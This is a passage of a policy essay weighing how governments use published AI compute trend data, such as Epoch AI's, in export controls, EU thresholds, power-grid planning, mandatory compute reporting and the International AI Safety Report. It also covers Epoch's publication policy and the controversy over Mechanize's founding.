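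The bureau's explanation does not show whether it used Epoch's forecast. Where it justifies the allowances, it refers to "an extensive analysis" and names no author or dataset. For the claim that compute predicts performance, it relies on "empirical evidence compiled by leading AI researchers", again without names. It may have had in mind the scaling-law papers of 2020 and 2022 rather than any trend data, because it adds that researchers disagree over whether to enlarge the model or the dataset, which was the subject of those papers. It also had other sources, since the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies took part in the review, and officials could ask Nvidia or the laboratories directly. On the grades of reliance, the bureau used trend data of some kind in its analysis, but its explanation does not even cite Epoch's.

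Later estimates suggest the bureau's forecast was too low. If the bureau set the allowance for the end of 2026 to match the largest training cluster a year earlier, it expected that cluster to have about 270,000 H100s. CNAS, using Epoch's data on announced capacity, puts the world's largest AI data centre in December 2025 at roughly 450,000 H200-equivalents. The comparison is loose, because one site can house several clusters. But a gap that large would have made the limits stricter than the bureau intended, and published estimates would have let outsiders point this out at the annual review the framework promised.

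Officials hardly needed estimates to run the system from day to day. The regulatory text, archived online as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), leaves chips exported before 2025 out of the country totals, so the Bureau of Industry and Security would never have had to find out how many chips a country already owned. It would have added up the licences it granted, and a dashboard on its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* page was to show the running total. For this purpose the government had better data than any outsider, as sceptics of premise 2 would expect.

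Most of the framework's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration told its enforcement officials not to enforce them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The bureau said it would formally rescind the framework and issue a replacement later. The H200 rule, which followed eight months later, covers sales to China, where the framework had changed nothing, and sets no limits for the countries in the middle group, so it is not the promised replacement.

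The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments on the framework. One of them, *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cited Epoch's analyses as evidence that export controls had left Chinese companies short of compute. The administration was already preparing to drop the framework when the comment period closed, so this evidence had little chance to affect the outcome.

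### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The bureau, whose policy had been to normally refuse licences, issued the rule five weeks later. Under the rule, it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips also have to pass a test at an American laboratory. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the test brings it into the United States on its way to China, and a 25% import tariff then works as an export fee.

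Under the rule, a seller may also ship to China, over a chip's lifetime, no more than half as many as it has sold for use in the United States. People outside the company can't tell from the percentage alone how many chips that is. CNAS calculated the number as follows.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips sold by the end of 2025 | 4.3 million | Epoch AI's sales data |
| H200s among them | 2 million | CNAS's inference from the H200's later launch |
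| AMD's MI325X, the other chip subject to the tariff | 97,000 H200-equivalents | Epoch AI's sales data |
| Share sold to US customers | 85% | Epoch AI's supercomputer survey, early 2025 |
| Permitted share of US sales | 50% | The rule |

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000

The weakest input is the second, Nvidia's sales of the H200 alone, which is inferred. If the true number were 1.5 million or 2.5 million, the cap would be about 680,000 or 1.1 million. The 85% matters less, because Epoch's survey implies nearly 87%, which would raise the result by only about 20,000 chips. But the survey measured where all kinds of AI chips were located in early 2025, and CNAS applied it to one chip model at the end of that year. CNAS also assumed that the government would license only the two chips subject to the tariff. If it licensed every chip below the performance limits, the total would rise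 to 2.3 million.

CNAS then estimated that the 890,000 is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, and close to all the compute that OpenAI was using in late 2025. The first comparison is the least certain, and the only one that depends on forecasts of Chinese production. The cap equals nearly four years of that production on SemiAnalysis's forecast and about a year and a half on Bloomberg's. The sales would be large on either forecast, so CNAS's warning holds even though the exact multiple is uncertain.

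IAPS's later *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because it took its figure of 900,000 chips for the cap from CNAS. CNAS expected the cap to stay roughly the same because American customers had moved on to newer chips. IAPS expected it to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter before levelling off, which over a full year would take it to 1.5 million. Epoch's data show Hopper sales almost flat during 2025, which supports CNAS's forecast.

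A second memo, IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, concluded that sales up to the cap would increase China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected baseline for 2026. The first memo had described a doubling of China's access to compute. If 890,000 chips amount to a 250% increase, the baseline is about 360,000 H200-equivalents, close to one year of Chinese production. The second memo therefore seems to compare the sales with China's new supply in 2026 and exclude the chips China already owned. The increase would be smaller relative to the whole stock. This problem affects the memo's other comparisons less. For instance, the memo estimated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026.

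These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts of what China would receive. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers were reportedly telling import agents that H200s could not enter the country, while the authorities told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. CNAS thought the ambiguity might be deliberate, since it protected demand for Huawei's chips and gave Beijing bargaining power. Nvidia said it was going ahead with production for Chinese customers. Actual shipments by late 2026 depended on both governments. The bureau can count shipments far better than Epoch or CNAS can, because it handles every licence.

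### Who used the data

In the H200 case, the evidence shows critics using Epoch's data, not officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), names no outside data and does not mention the 50% cap. It presents the rule as carrying out a decision the president had already made. The cap also requires no outside estimate, because exporters such as Nvidia must give the bureau their American sales figures when they apply.

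This case still offers some support for publication. Without Epoch's sales data, only the government and Nvidia, which wanted to sell, would have known what half of US sales amounted to. Congress was considering several bills to limit chip exports when IAPS wrote its first memo, and legislators need a number that does not come from the seller to judge such bills. Publishing one is a public service, but so far there is no sign that the number has changed a rule.

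The bureau's basic tools give premise 2 some support. IAPS reports that its enforcement work has been described as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel". An agency with such tools may well depend on free outside research even where the law lets it demand better figures. The Diffusion Framework shows a little of this dependence, since the bureau cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. That is evidence that officials read public sources on smuggling, but not that they use public estimates of compute.

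### Whether a national lead counts as governance value

Even if published estimates had persuaded officials to tighten one of these rules, supporters and critics of export controls would disagree about whether the result was a gain.

Supporters of export controls argue that they keep dangerous technology from people who would misuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains a model's weights and so keeps its full abilities permanently. It also argued that a staged release would give researchers time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. Chips suit this purpose because governments can count and intercept them. Supporters also have evidence that the controls work, at least in part, since CNAS notes that Chinese AI companies name the chip shortage as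 the main obstacle to their progress.

Critics who worry about an AI race can cite the same officials' stated aims. The framework's legal basis is a statute under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in technology. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that the framework would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Anthropic, an AI company, called the framework "essential to winning strategic competition with China" in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). On this view, the controls are a way to compete by slowing a rival, and a government uses estimates of national computing power to check its lead.

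The argument over the H200 strengthens the critics' reading, because people on both sides appealed to national advantage, and few people using the compute estimates were asking whether anybody should slow down. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". CNAS opposed them, arguing that strong controls were the surest way for the United States to lead in AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had similarly objected to the Diffusion Framework, arguing that American success depends on spreading American models as widely as possible.

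Much of the disagreement is about how American laboratories would use a lead. A control that gives them an extra year lowers the risk if they use it to test their models more thoroughly, but mostly changes who builds the next model first if they use it to train sooner. The framework did not settle this. The bureau's conditions for data centres covered cybersecurity, supply chains and staff, but did not require any laboratory to use its lead for safety. It is also unclear how a rival responds when it cannot buy chips. China might fall behind, or it might put more money into making its own, and a range of 227,000 to 606,000 chips a year is too wide to show which is happening.

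Some export controls mainly serve security, while others mainly preserve an American lead in AI. Both supporters and most critics of racing see a benefit in keeping the weights of a very capable model away from a terrorist group. Holding India or Poland 12 months behind the frontier is harder to defend to someone who does not already think an American lead is good for everybody. The bureau justified those limits by the risk that chips would be passed on to China, so they are partly a security measure, but their benefit depends on the contest with China.

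Estimates of national stocks would have a less disputed use if governments ever agreed to limit AI computing, or even report it to each other. Each side would want an independent check on what the other declared, and critics of racing would presumably welcome it. The estimates would first have to become much more accurate. Two forecasts of one country's annual output differ by a factor of 2.4, and three million chips can pass through a front company before researchers notice, so a government could hide a large breach within the margin of error.

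## Trend data as advance warning for governments

Governments can use trend data before they have any rule in mind, to judge when a development will arrive and when to start preparing for it. They need enough lead time to notice a change, agree on a response and put it into force. If that takes three years, a warning one year ahead comes two years too late. Training compute is a good candidate for advance warning because it has grown steadily enough to extrapolate.

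### How far the frontier moves while a law takes effect

The time that training compute takes to grow tenfold depends on its yearly growth factor, g:

months to grow tenfold = 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln g

In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that compute grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a fivefold rate. At these rates, compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months.

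EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, almost 32 months later. Over that time, training compute would rise about 40-fold at the lower rate and about 70-fold at the higher one. Legislators who wanted the rules to fit frontier models when enforcement began had to plan for training runs far larger than any they had seen. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, which shortens its response time and so helps as much as a longer warning would.

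Estimates of actual training runs show how good the warning would have been. The table starts from Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023. The last column gives Epoch's estimates, most taken from *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that republishes Epoch's data.

| Date | Largest run if compute grew 4–5× a year (FLOP) | Largest run estimated so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 (starting point) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 |
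| February 2025 | 2.5–3.3 × 10^26 | GPT-4.5, 4 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | 4.5–6.4 × 10^26 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 |
| August 2026 | 2–3.5 × 10^27 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 |

The trend was a good guide for 19 months, although growth came in jumps. For 14 months, no estimated run used more compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and then GPT-4.5 used about eight times as much. An official who checked the record in January 2025 could have concluded that growth had stopped, a month before xAI and OpenAI released much larger models. The jumps also delayed the first run above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, which the trend implied would happen by about June 2024. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the executive order that set the threshold.

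After July 2025 the estimates fall behind the trend. By August 2026 the largest estimated run was four to seven times smaller than the trend implied, and Grok 4 was still the largest in late November. One reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's total. A shortage of hardware is a less likely reason. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Used for a single run at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP a day and finish a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in two months. A developer may have completed a run that large without disclosing enough for an outside estimate. Epoch still reports fivefold growth, but it fits that rate to the five largest models at any time since 2020, so a single slow year changes it little.

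An error of this size would have mattered little to the EU. The largest training run is now estimated at 50 times the EU's 10^25 threshold, while the trend implied 200 to 350 times. From either figure, officials in 2023 could have seen that the threshold would cover far more than the frontier models by the time they could enforce it.

### What British public bodies paid for

Outside thresholds and export controls, most of the documented government customers for this research are British. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists "consultations" for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024/25 but names no published report. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, writes that it has worked with the department repeatedly "to inform their policy decisions". He adds that Epoch can't always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics, because it can't reveal the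 details of upcoming regulation.

This counts as commissioned, the second grade of reliance. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from knowing what the department asked or whether the answer changed anything. Epoch AI's review of its work in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) also mentions consultations with the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the department, so some of these may overlap with the commissioned work. Epoch's staff also briefed the government's AI directorate and took part in the first AI Energy Council, where ministers meet energy and technology companies. A briefing shows only that officials heard the numbers, so it is weaker evidence of reliance than a contract.

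The department's published analysis of Britain's computing needs takes its demand projections directly from a model by the consultancy McKinsey, according to the UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), a list of corrections to that analysis. Epoch may have influenced other decisions, but it did not supply the demand figures for the one forecast that outsiders can inspect.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, also commissioned work on compute trends. Epoch gave clients such as ARIA a short private report on their strategic questions and published the data it had collected. In 2025 ARIA paid for a brief analysis of successive generations of AI chips. A research funder could use such work to judge which hardware problems the industry will solve without its funding, but no public document connects Epoch's findings to a particular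 grant.

Published data can reach officials without a contract. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank, told Epoch that a report on Germany's compute strategy "relied heavily" on Epoch's database of chip clusters, and that the report informed conversations with senior policymakers. This is evidence of use by a think tank, and whether the government itself relied on the data is unknown. Epoch collected the comment in a survey of people who benefit from its work, so it is more likely to have heard from satisfied users than from officials who ignored the research.

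### Planning for electricity

Electricity planners need especially long lead times. Epoch estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, while a new power station or high-voltage line often takes longer. A grid operator that waits for a developer's application may therefore be unable to supply the site when it opens. A forecast based on compute trends could give the operator several more years of notice.

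The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works with electricity companies, commissioned a forecast of AI's power demand from Epoch for its report *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). According to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* (2025), the power needed to train a leading model had more than doubled every year for a decade, and a single training run would need over 4 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. S&P Global reported the forecast that the power demand of all American AI would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, or over 5% of the country's generating capacity.

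AI's power demand affects national and local grid planners differently. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users) each take about a third of AI's power. Companies can spread inference over many places, so it adds to demand across the country. A large training run needs its power in one place or a few, so a local grid may have to supply several gigawatts to a single customer.

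The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, forecast in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that training runs could need up to 1 GW in a single place by 2028. So far that forecast looks cautious. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest sites were approaching 1 GW in November 2026. Two more doublings would produce a 4 GW site by mid-2028, although a company may not use a whole site for one run.

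Forecasts for the whole sector disagree more. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, while EPRI and Epoch expected a tenfold rise in American AI power. The IEA counts electricity consumed and EPRI counts capacity, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. EPRI bases the scenarios in its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) on actual projects. In the low case, developers finish most of the data centres now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and data centres of all kinds use 9% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. In the high case, they use 17%. A list of projects is better evidence for the next few years, but it is little help in predicting sites that nobody has yet proposed.

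Epoch's work for EPRI counts as commissioned, though EPRI is not a government. Epoch says the aim was to help EPRI and its partners plan for AI's effect on electricity grids. There is no sign so far that a utility or regulator built, delayed or cancelled anything because of the forecast.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most prominent official use of the data is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments asked for after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. It brought together more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its chart of training compute since 2012 comes from Epoch, and it gives the same fivefold yearly growth. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) contributed four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows,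 continues or accelerates. The scenario in which progress continues assumes that compute will not hit substantial limits before 2030, and Epoch's data is one of two sources for that assumption.

Bengio and colleagues make two different projections from the same growth rate. They write in their summary of the chapter on future capabilities that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030. In the main text, they write that the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times today's compute if the trend continues until 2030. A 125-fold increase takes three years of fivefold annual growth, and a 3,000-fold increase takes about five. Starting from Grok 4, the largest training run would use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP under the first projection and about 1.5 × 10^30 under the second. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the difference, so an official could come away with either number.

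Strictly, this use of the data belongs in the first grade, cited. The data did enter the analysis, but the third grade requires a decision that the analysis supported, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Their use of the data is also not fully independent evidence of its quality, since one of the writers, Anson Ho, works at Epoch and Sevilla was an informal reviewer. The report does put the numbers before many governments that have never commissioned such research.

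### Warnings that governments did not act on

Critics can object that governments had the warnings and did little with them. For example, the UK government's paper for the 2023 summit, *Frontier AI*, reported that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade and included Epoch's chart of its growth across OpenAI's models. Officials expected rapid progress to continue for several years and the cost of developing a leading model to reach hundreds of millions or even billions of pounds. Both expectations held up well. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. Yet they found, more than two years after the summit, that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into legal duties.

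Defenders can reply that officials can use a growth rate to estimate when more capable models will arrive, but not which harms those models will cause. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in a bad rule, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. The British officials concluded in 2023 that more research was needed, and governments paid for it, including the international report. But the summit was already planned when the paper appeared, so the compute figures can't have caused it.

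The possibility that governments will ignore warnings lowers the estimated value of trend data for governance, because even an accurate warning does nothing for governance if nobody acts on it. A government might still act on a later warning, but that depends on political will, which better data on compute cannot create.

### Forecasts that mislead planners

Officials could also make the opposite mistake and trust an extrapolation too much. In July 2025 the British department published an estimate of greenhouse gas emissions from AI computing. It replaced this in April 2026 with an estimate of 34 to 123 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the country's projected total. The department said only that the change reflected new analysis. The corrected text also puts annual water use in 2035 at 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres. The unit is probably wrong, since the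 world withdraws about 4 trillion cubic metres of fresh water a year.

Extrapolating from a short period is risky. Epoch's figures show that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A planner who projected the 2023 rate two years ahead would have expected a 36-fold rise, but the actual rise was about sixfold.

Planners cannot avoid forecasting. A grid company that ignores the trend is predicting that demand will stay where it is, which would have been a worse guess than the trend in every recent year. The British emissions estimate depended on assumptions about electricity generation as well as computing, so its revision does not show that the compute trend was wrong. A public trend also makes errors easier to find, since anyone can compare last year's projection with this year's data. Forecasters can also name in advance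 what would break the trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

These replies work better for decisions that officials can revise. The European Commission can change a threshold again, and a regulator that hires too many engineers can reassign them. But a power station built for demand that never comes loses money for decades, usually at the expense of electricity customers. For that kind of decision, planners should use the trend to decide when to start permits and studies, and wait for signed contracts before paying for construction.

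## Whether the numbers must be public, and who produces them

Regulators, export officials and grid planners all have some use for trend data, but it doesn't have to be public for them to use it. Premise 2 of the case for publishing is that governments have no other source as good. If they do, officials could keep most of the governance value without publication, and investors and rival companies would learn much less.

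### Four ways to inform a government

Officials can read open publications such as Epoch's database, ask researchers to brief them privately, require developers to report their compute in confidence, or set up a public body to measure it. The table compares these routes. "Leakage" means how much of the information reaches investors.

| Route | Accuracy | Coverage | Timeliness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
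| Open publication | Within a factor of 3 to 31 for one model, better for trends | Worldwide, but with a compute figure for only 38% of Epoch's models | Usually after a model's release | Complete |
| Private briefings | The same estimates, with fewer people to correct them | Whatever the researcher tracks | On request | Low, unless the researcher also sells to investors |
| Mandatory confidential reporting | Potentially the best, from developers' own records | Companies within the law's reach | Before or during training | Low while officials keep the secret |
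| Measurement by a government body | High where its staff have access | Companies that cooperate or must admit inspectors | Slow to set up | Depends on what the body publishes |

Private briefings are the closest alternative to publication, because the researcher uses the same evidence and formulas. How much they reduce leakage depends on who else the researcher works for. Epoch AI lists investment firms, hardware makers, energy companies and consultancies among the partners it provides with consultations and private reports. If Epoch stopped publishing but kept this business, investment firms could still buy its findings after journalists had lost access to them.

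No government is publicly known to have measured training compute itself. The nearest American candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests the safety of new models. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. The centre would struggle to take on measuring compute as well. It would also need access to developers' records or data centres, which would require much the same legal powers as mandatory reporting.

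### The American attempt at mandatory reporting

The United States came close to mandatory reporting in 2024. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security set out a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. The rule would have covered any American company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. At the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, that is a cluster of about 100,000 chips. Such a cluster would need about a month to reach the limit for a training run, assuming 40% utilisation:

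10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Companies would have emailed the bureau every quarter about any such run or cluster, including those they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected this to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year.

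Reports under the proposed rule would have come earlier than public estimates. Epoch could not estimate that Grok 3 had passed 10^26 FLOP until after xAI released it in February 2025. If the rule had been in force, xAI would have had to report the run by October 2024, either as under way or as planned for the next six months.

The proposed rule would also have reduced arguments about what to count, because it defined training to include later fine-tuning and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain. The compulsory questions did not mention a run's total compute, so the bureau would have learned that a model had passed 10^26 operations without necessarily learning by how much. It could have asked, since those questions were a minimum.

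The proposal also shows officials using public data when they had confidential data. In January 2024 the bureau had sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models. Eight months later, when it had to explain why the rule would not burden small businesses, it said the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch's tracking of large models in a footnote. The bureau had promised to keep survey answers confidential, so it may have needed a source it could cite publicly. This reaches the third grade of reliance, use in the analysis, though only for a minor finding. Epoch's data was not decisive, because the bureau also argued that small companies could not afford that much computing power.

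The proposal lost its main basis when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and there is no sign that the bureau ever finished the rule. The bureau's power to demand answers came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence, so the revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but left the legal authority in place.

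The nearest equivalent still in force is the EU AI Act's notification duty, which gives the Commission much less warning than the bureau would have had. Because the duty has a two-week deadline, the Commission may not hear about a model until training begins, and it hears only about models that fall under EU law.

### The 2026 review framework

The current American arrangement does not use compute. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order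 seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory and a later one would have given the government 90 days.

Officials can learn far more about a model's dangers from such a review than from the model's training compute. The review weakens premise 1 a little, because this part of American policy has no obvious need for compute estimates. But it happens only after the model exists, and it covers only developers who volunteer. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that refusing could have serious enough consequences to make participation almost mandatory in practice. Even then, testing finished models cannot help officials forecast how many large models will appear in two years, so it can't replace trend data for planning.

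### Whether officials could check what companies report

A government with strong enough powers could check confidential reports without any public estimates. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. An inspector who knew the number of chips, the training time and the measured utilisation could apply the hardware formula without guessing and compare the result with that of the parameter formula.

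Reports on clusters would provide another check. Suppose a company whose cluster has a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second declares that a 90-day run stayed below 10^26 operations. The cluster would have had to average under 13% of its peak speed, far below the usual range, so an official would know to ask more questions.

Public estimates would add little in such a case. If a company declares 9 × 10^25 and outsiders think it used 1.2 × 10^26, they cannot show that the declaration is false when their estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. Public estimates are more useful for spotting a company that has reported nothing, or one in a country where the government has no powers. They would also help the European Commission, which has few staff to check providers' declarations, though they would help least with developers that disclose little.

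Outside auditors could eventually do some of this work. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitments described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern model safety and the companies' internal controls, with no mention of compute.

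### Who loses if the data are closed

Confidential reporting informs the government that collects the reports and hardly anyone else. Under the 2024 proposal, the Defense Production Act would have barred the bureau from disclosing companies' answers unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defence. Smaller states would lose the most without public estimates, because they cannot compel American or Chinese laboratories to report to them. India, for example, would have had a limited chip allowance under the Diffusion Framework. Without them, it could not have judged whether the limits kept its companies 12 months behind the frontier, as the bureau intended, or further back.

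Legislators and researchers would also lose out, as they already have with the 2026 review framework. On 4 August, officials previewed it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI but did not plan to publish it, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. The administration's defenders cited national security and said the document was still changing.

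Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that this arrangement gave an advantage to large companies, which had seen the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government released 132 pages, which revealed very little according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It also declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

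The comparison with compute data is imperfect, because these people wanted to read the government's own rules, and a company has a better claim to keep its training runs private. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, similarly told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. This suggests that governments could collect each company's compute figures in confidence and publish totals, such as the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and the yearly growth rate.

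Publishing only totals would serve legislators and planners fairly well. It would also hide much of what a rival wants to know, though with at most 15 companies by the bureau's estimate, people could often guess which one caused a jump. It would do less to limit investor spillover, since an investor deciding whether to put money into AI as a whole cares about the growth rate, which officials would still publish. If they withheld the growth rate too, the public could not judge whether a compute threshold was out of date.

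Premise 2 is therefore false about what governments could arrange, though mostly true about what they have arranged so far. The United States and, to a lesser extent, the EU could get better figures than Epoch can on the companies they regulate. But the United States dropped its reporting proposal, the EU has limited means to check the declarations it receives, and most other governments have no way to make the leading developers report.

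In its 2024 proposal, the bureau used Epoch's work to help justify mandatory reporting. This is a small piece of evidence against the objection, which a critic could raise, that free public estimates make governments less likely to build something better.

### Epoch's publication policy

Governments that depend on public estimates depend heavily on one producer, Epoch. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, says he knows of no other organisation in the same niche. Epoch's decisions about what to publish and how to weigh the possible harm therefore matter to everyone who uses the data.

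Epoch explained its publication policy in 2022, after a reader asked how it avoided making people more excited about building larger models. The reader pointed to an article in *The Economist*, "The blessings of scale", that showed Epoch's work. Under the policy, any staff member could object to a colleague's announced plan to publish something. The staff would then discuss it, and Epoch would not publish if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit. If they could not agree, they would ask trusted outsiders for advice. Epoch shared some of its unpublished work privately, case by case.

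The policy had changed little by then. Epoch recalled three long discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. It also recalled at least three occasions when it dropped a project or removed information from an article, sometimes to avoid drawing attention to a topic. These decisions suggest that the staff considered harm, but outsiders cannot tell what they held back or whether they chose well. Epoch thought the marginal harm was small because big companies already had strong reasons to invest.

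By June 2025 Epoch AI had come to describe itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, a question on which Sevilla wrote that its staff disagree. It would work on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. In the same statement, he wrote that Epoch collects data to help decisions "in investments, governance and elsewhere". Investors are therefore among its intended users, and what critics call spillover is partly intentional.

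The statement lists five questions that Epoch asks before taking on a partner: whether the partnership will help Epoch understand AI better, whether the partner makes important decisions, whether the work will be public, whether Epoch can learn from the partner, and whether the price is fair. None is about harm the work might do. The 2022 policy may still exist alongside these questions, since Sevilla neither mentions nor withdraws it.

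Epoch pays for its public data with philanthropic grants and its own earnings. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and puts the profits back into its work, mainly the free data and independent reports. This complicates any proposal to cut investors off, because their fees help pay for the data that officials get for free. It is unclear how much investors contribute, since the statement doesn't break down Epoch's income.

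Epoch has also admitted one serious lapse in openness. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known test of mathematical ability, and Epoch revealed the source of the funding only to contributors who asked. Sevilla called this a mistake and promised to disclose funders before releasing future tests. FrontierMath is separate from the compute data, but the lapse gives users a reason to ask who pays for that data too.

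### The dispute over Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch and its associate director, left with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to found Mechanize. (According to Sevilla's statement, four staff left.) The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI to do ordinary jobs, and its stated aim was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Its backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

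*You Better Mechanize*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions from people who worry about advanced AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI risk, praised the Mechanize founders' research at Epoch but saw their company as another entrant in the race to build human-level AI. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had worked on public goods were using that work to speed AI up. Other critics argued that donors who wanted to make AI safer had, by funding Epoch, paid to train people who now wanted to accelerate it. Some asked whether an organisation should return unspent grants when its outlook changes.

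Defenders answered that Epoch had promised data and forecasts, which donors had received, and had never promised to slow AI down. Tao Lin, who had talked to the three founders over several years, said they had never seemed opposed to faster progress, so he did not feel betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing AI risk, replied that they had clearly presented safety as a priority, citing a comment from three months earlier in which Sevilla said he took AI risks seriously.

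Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, defended Mechanize for a different reason. He prefers specialised AI that automates particular tasks to a race for general superintelligence, and he thought the company might be a step in that direction. Ngo replied that a product meant to handle long, vaguely defined tasks and coordinate with others was among the least specialised he had seen a company pitch. They were disagreeing about what Mechanize would build, and the argument would have been much the same if its founders had come from a university.

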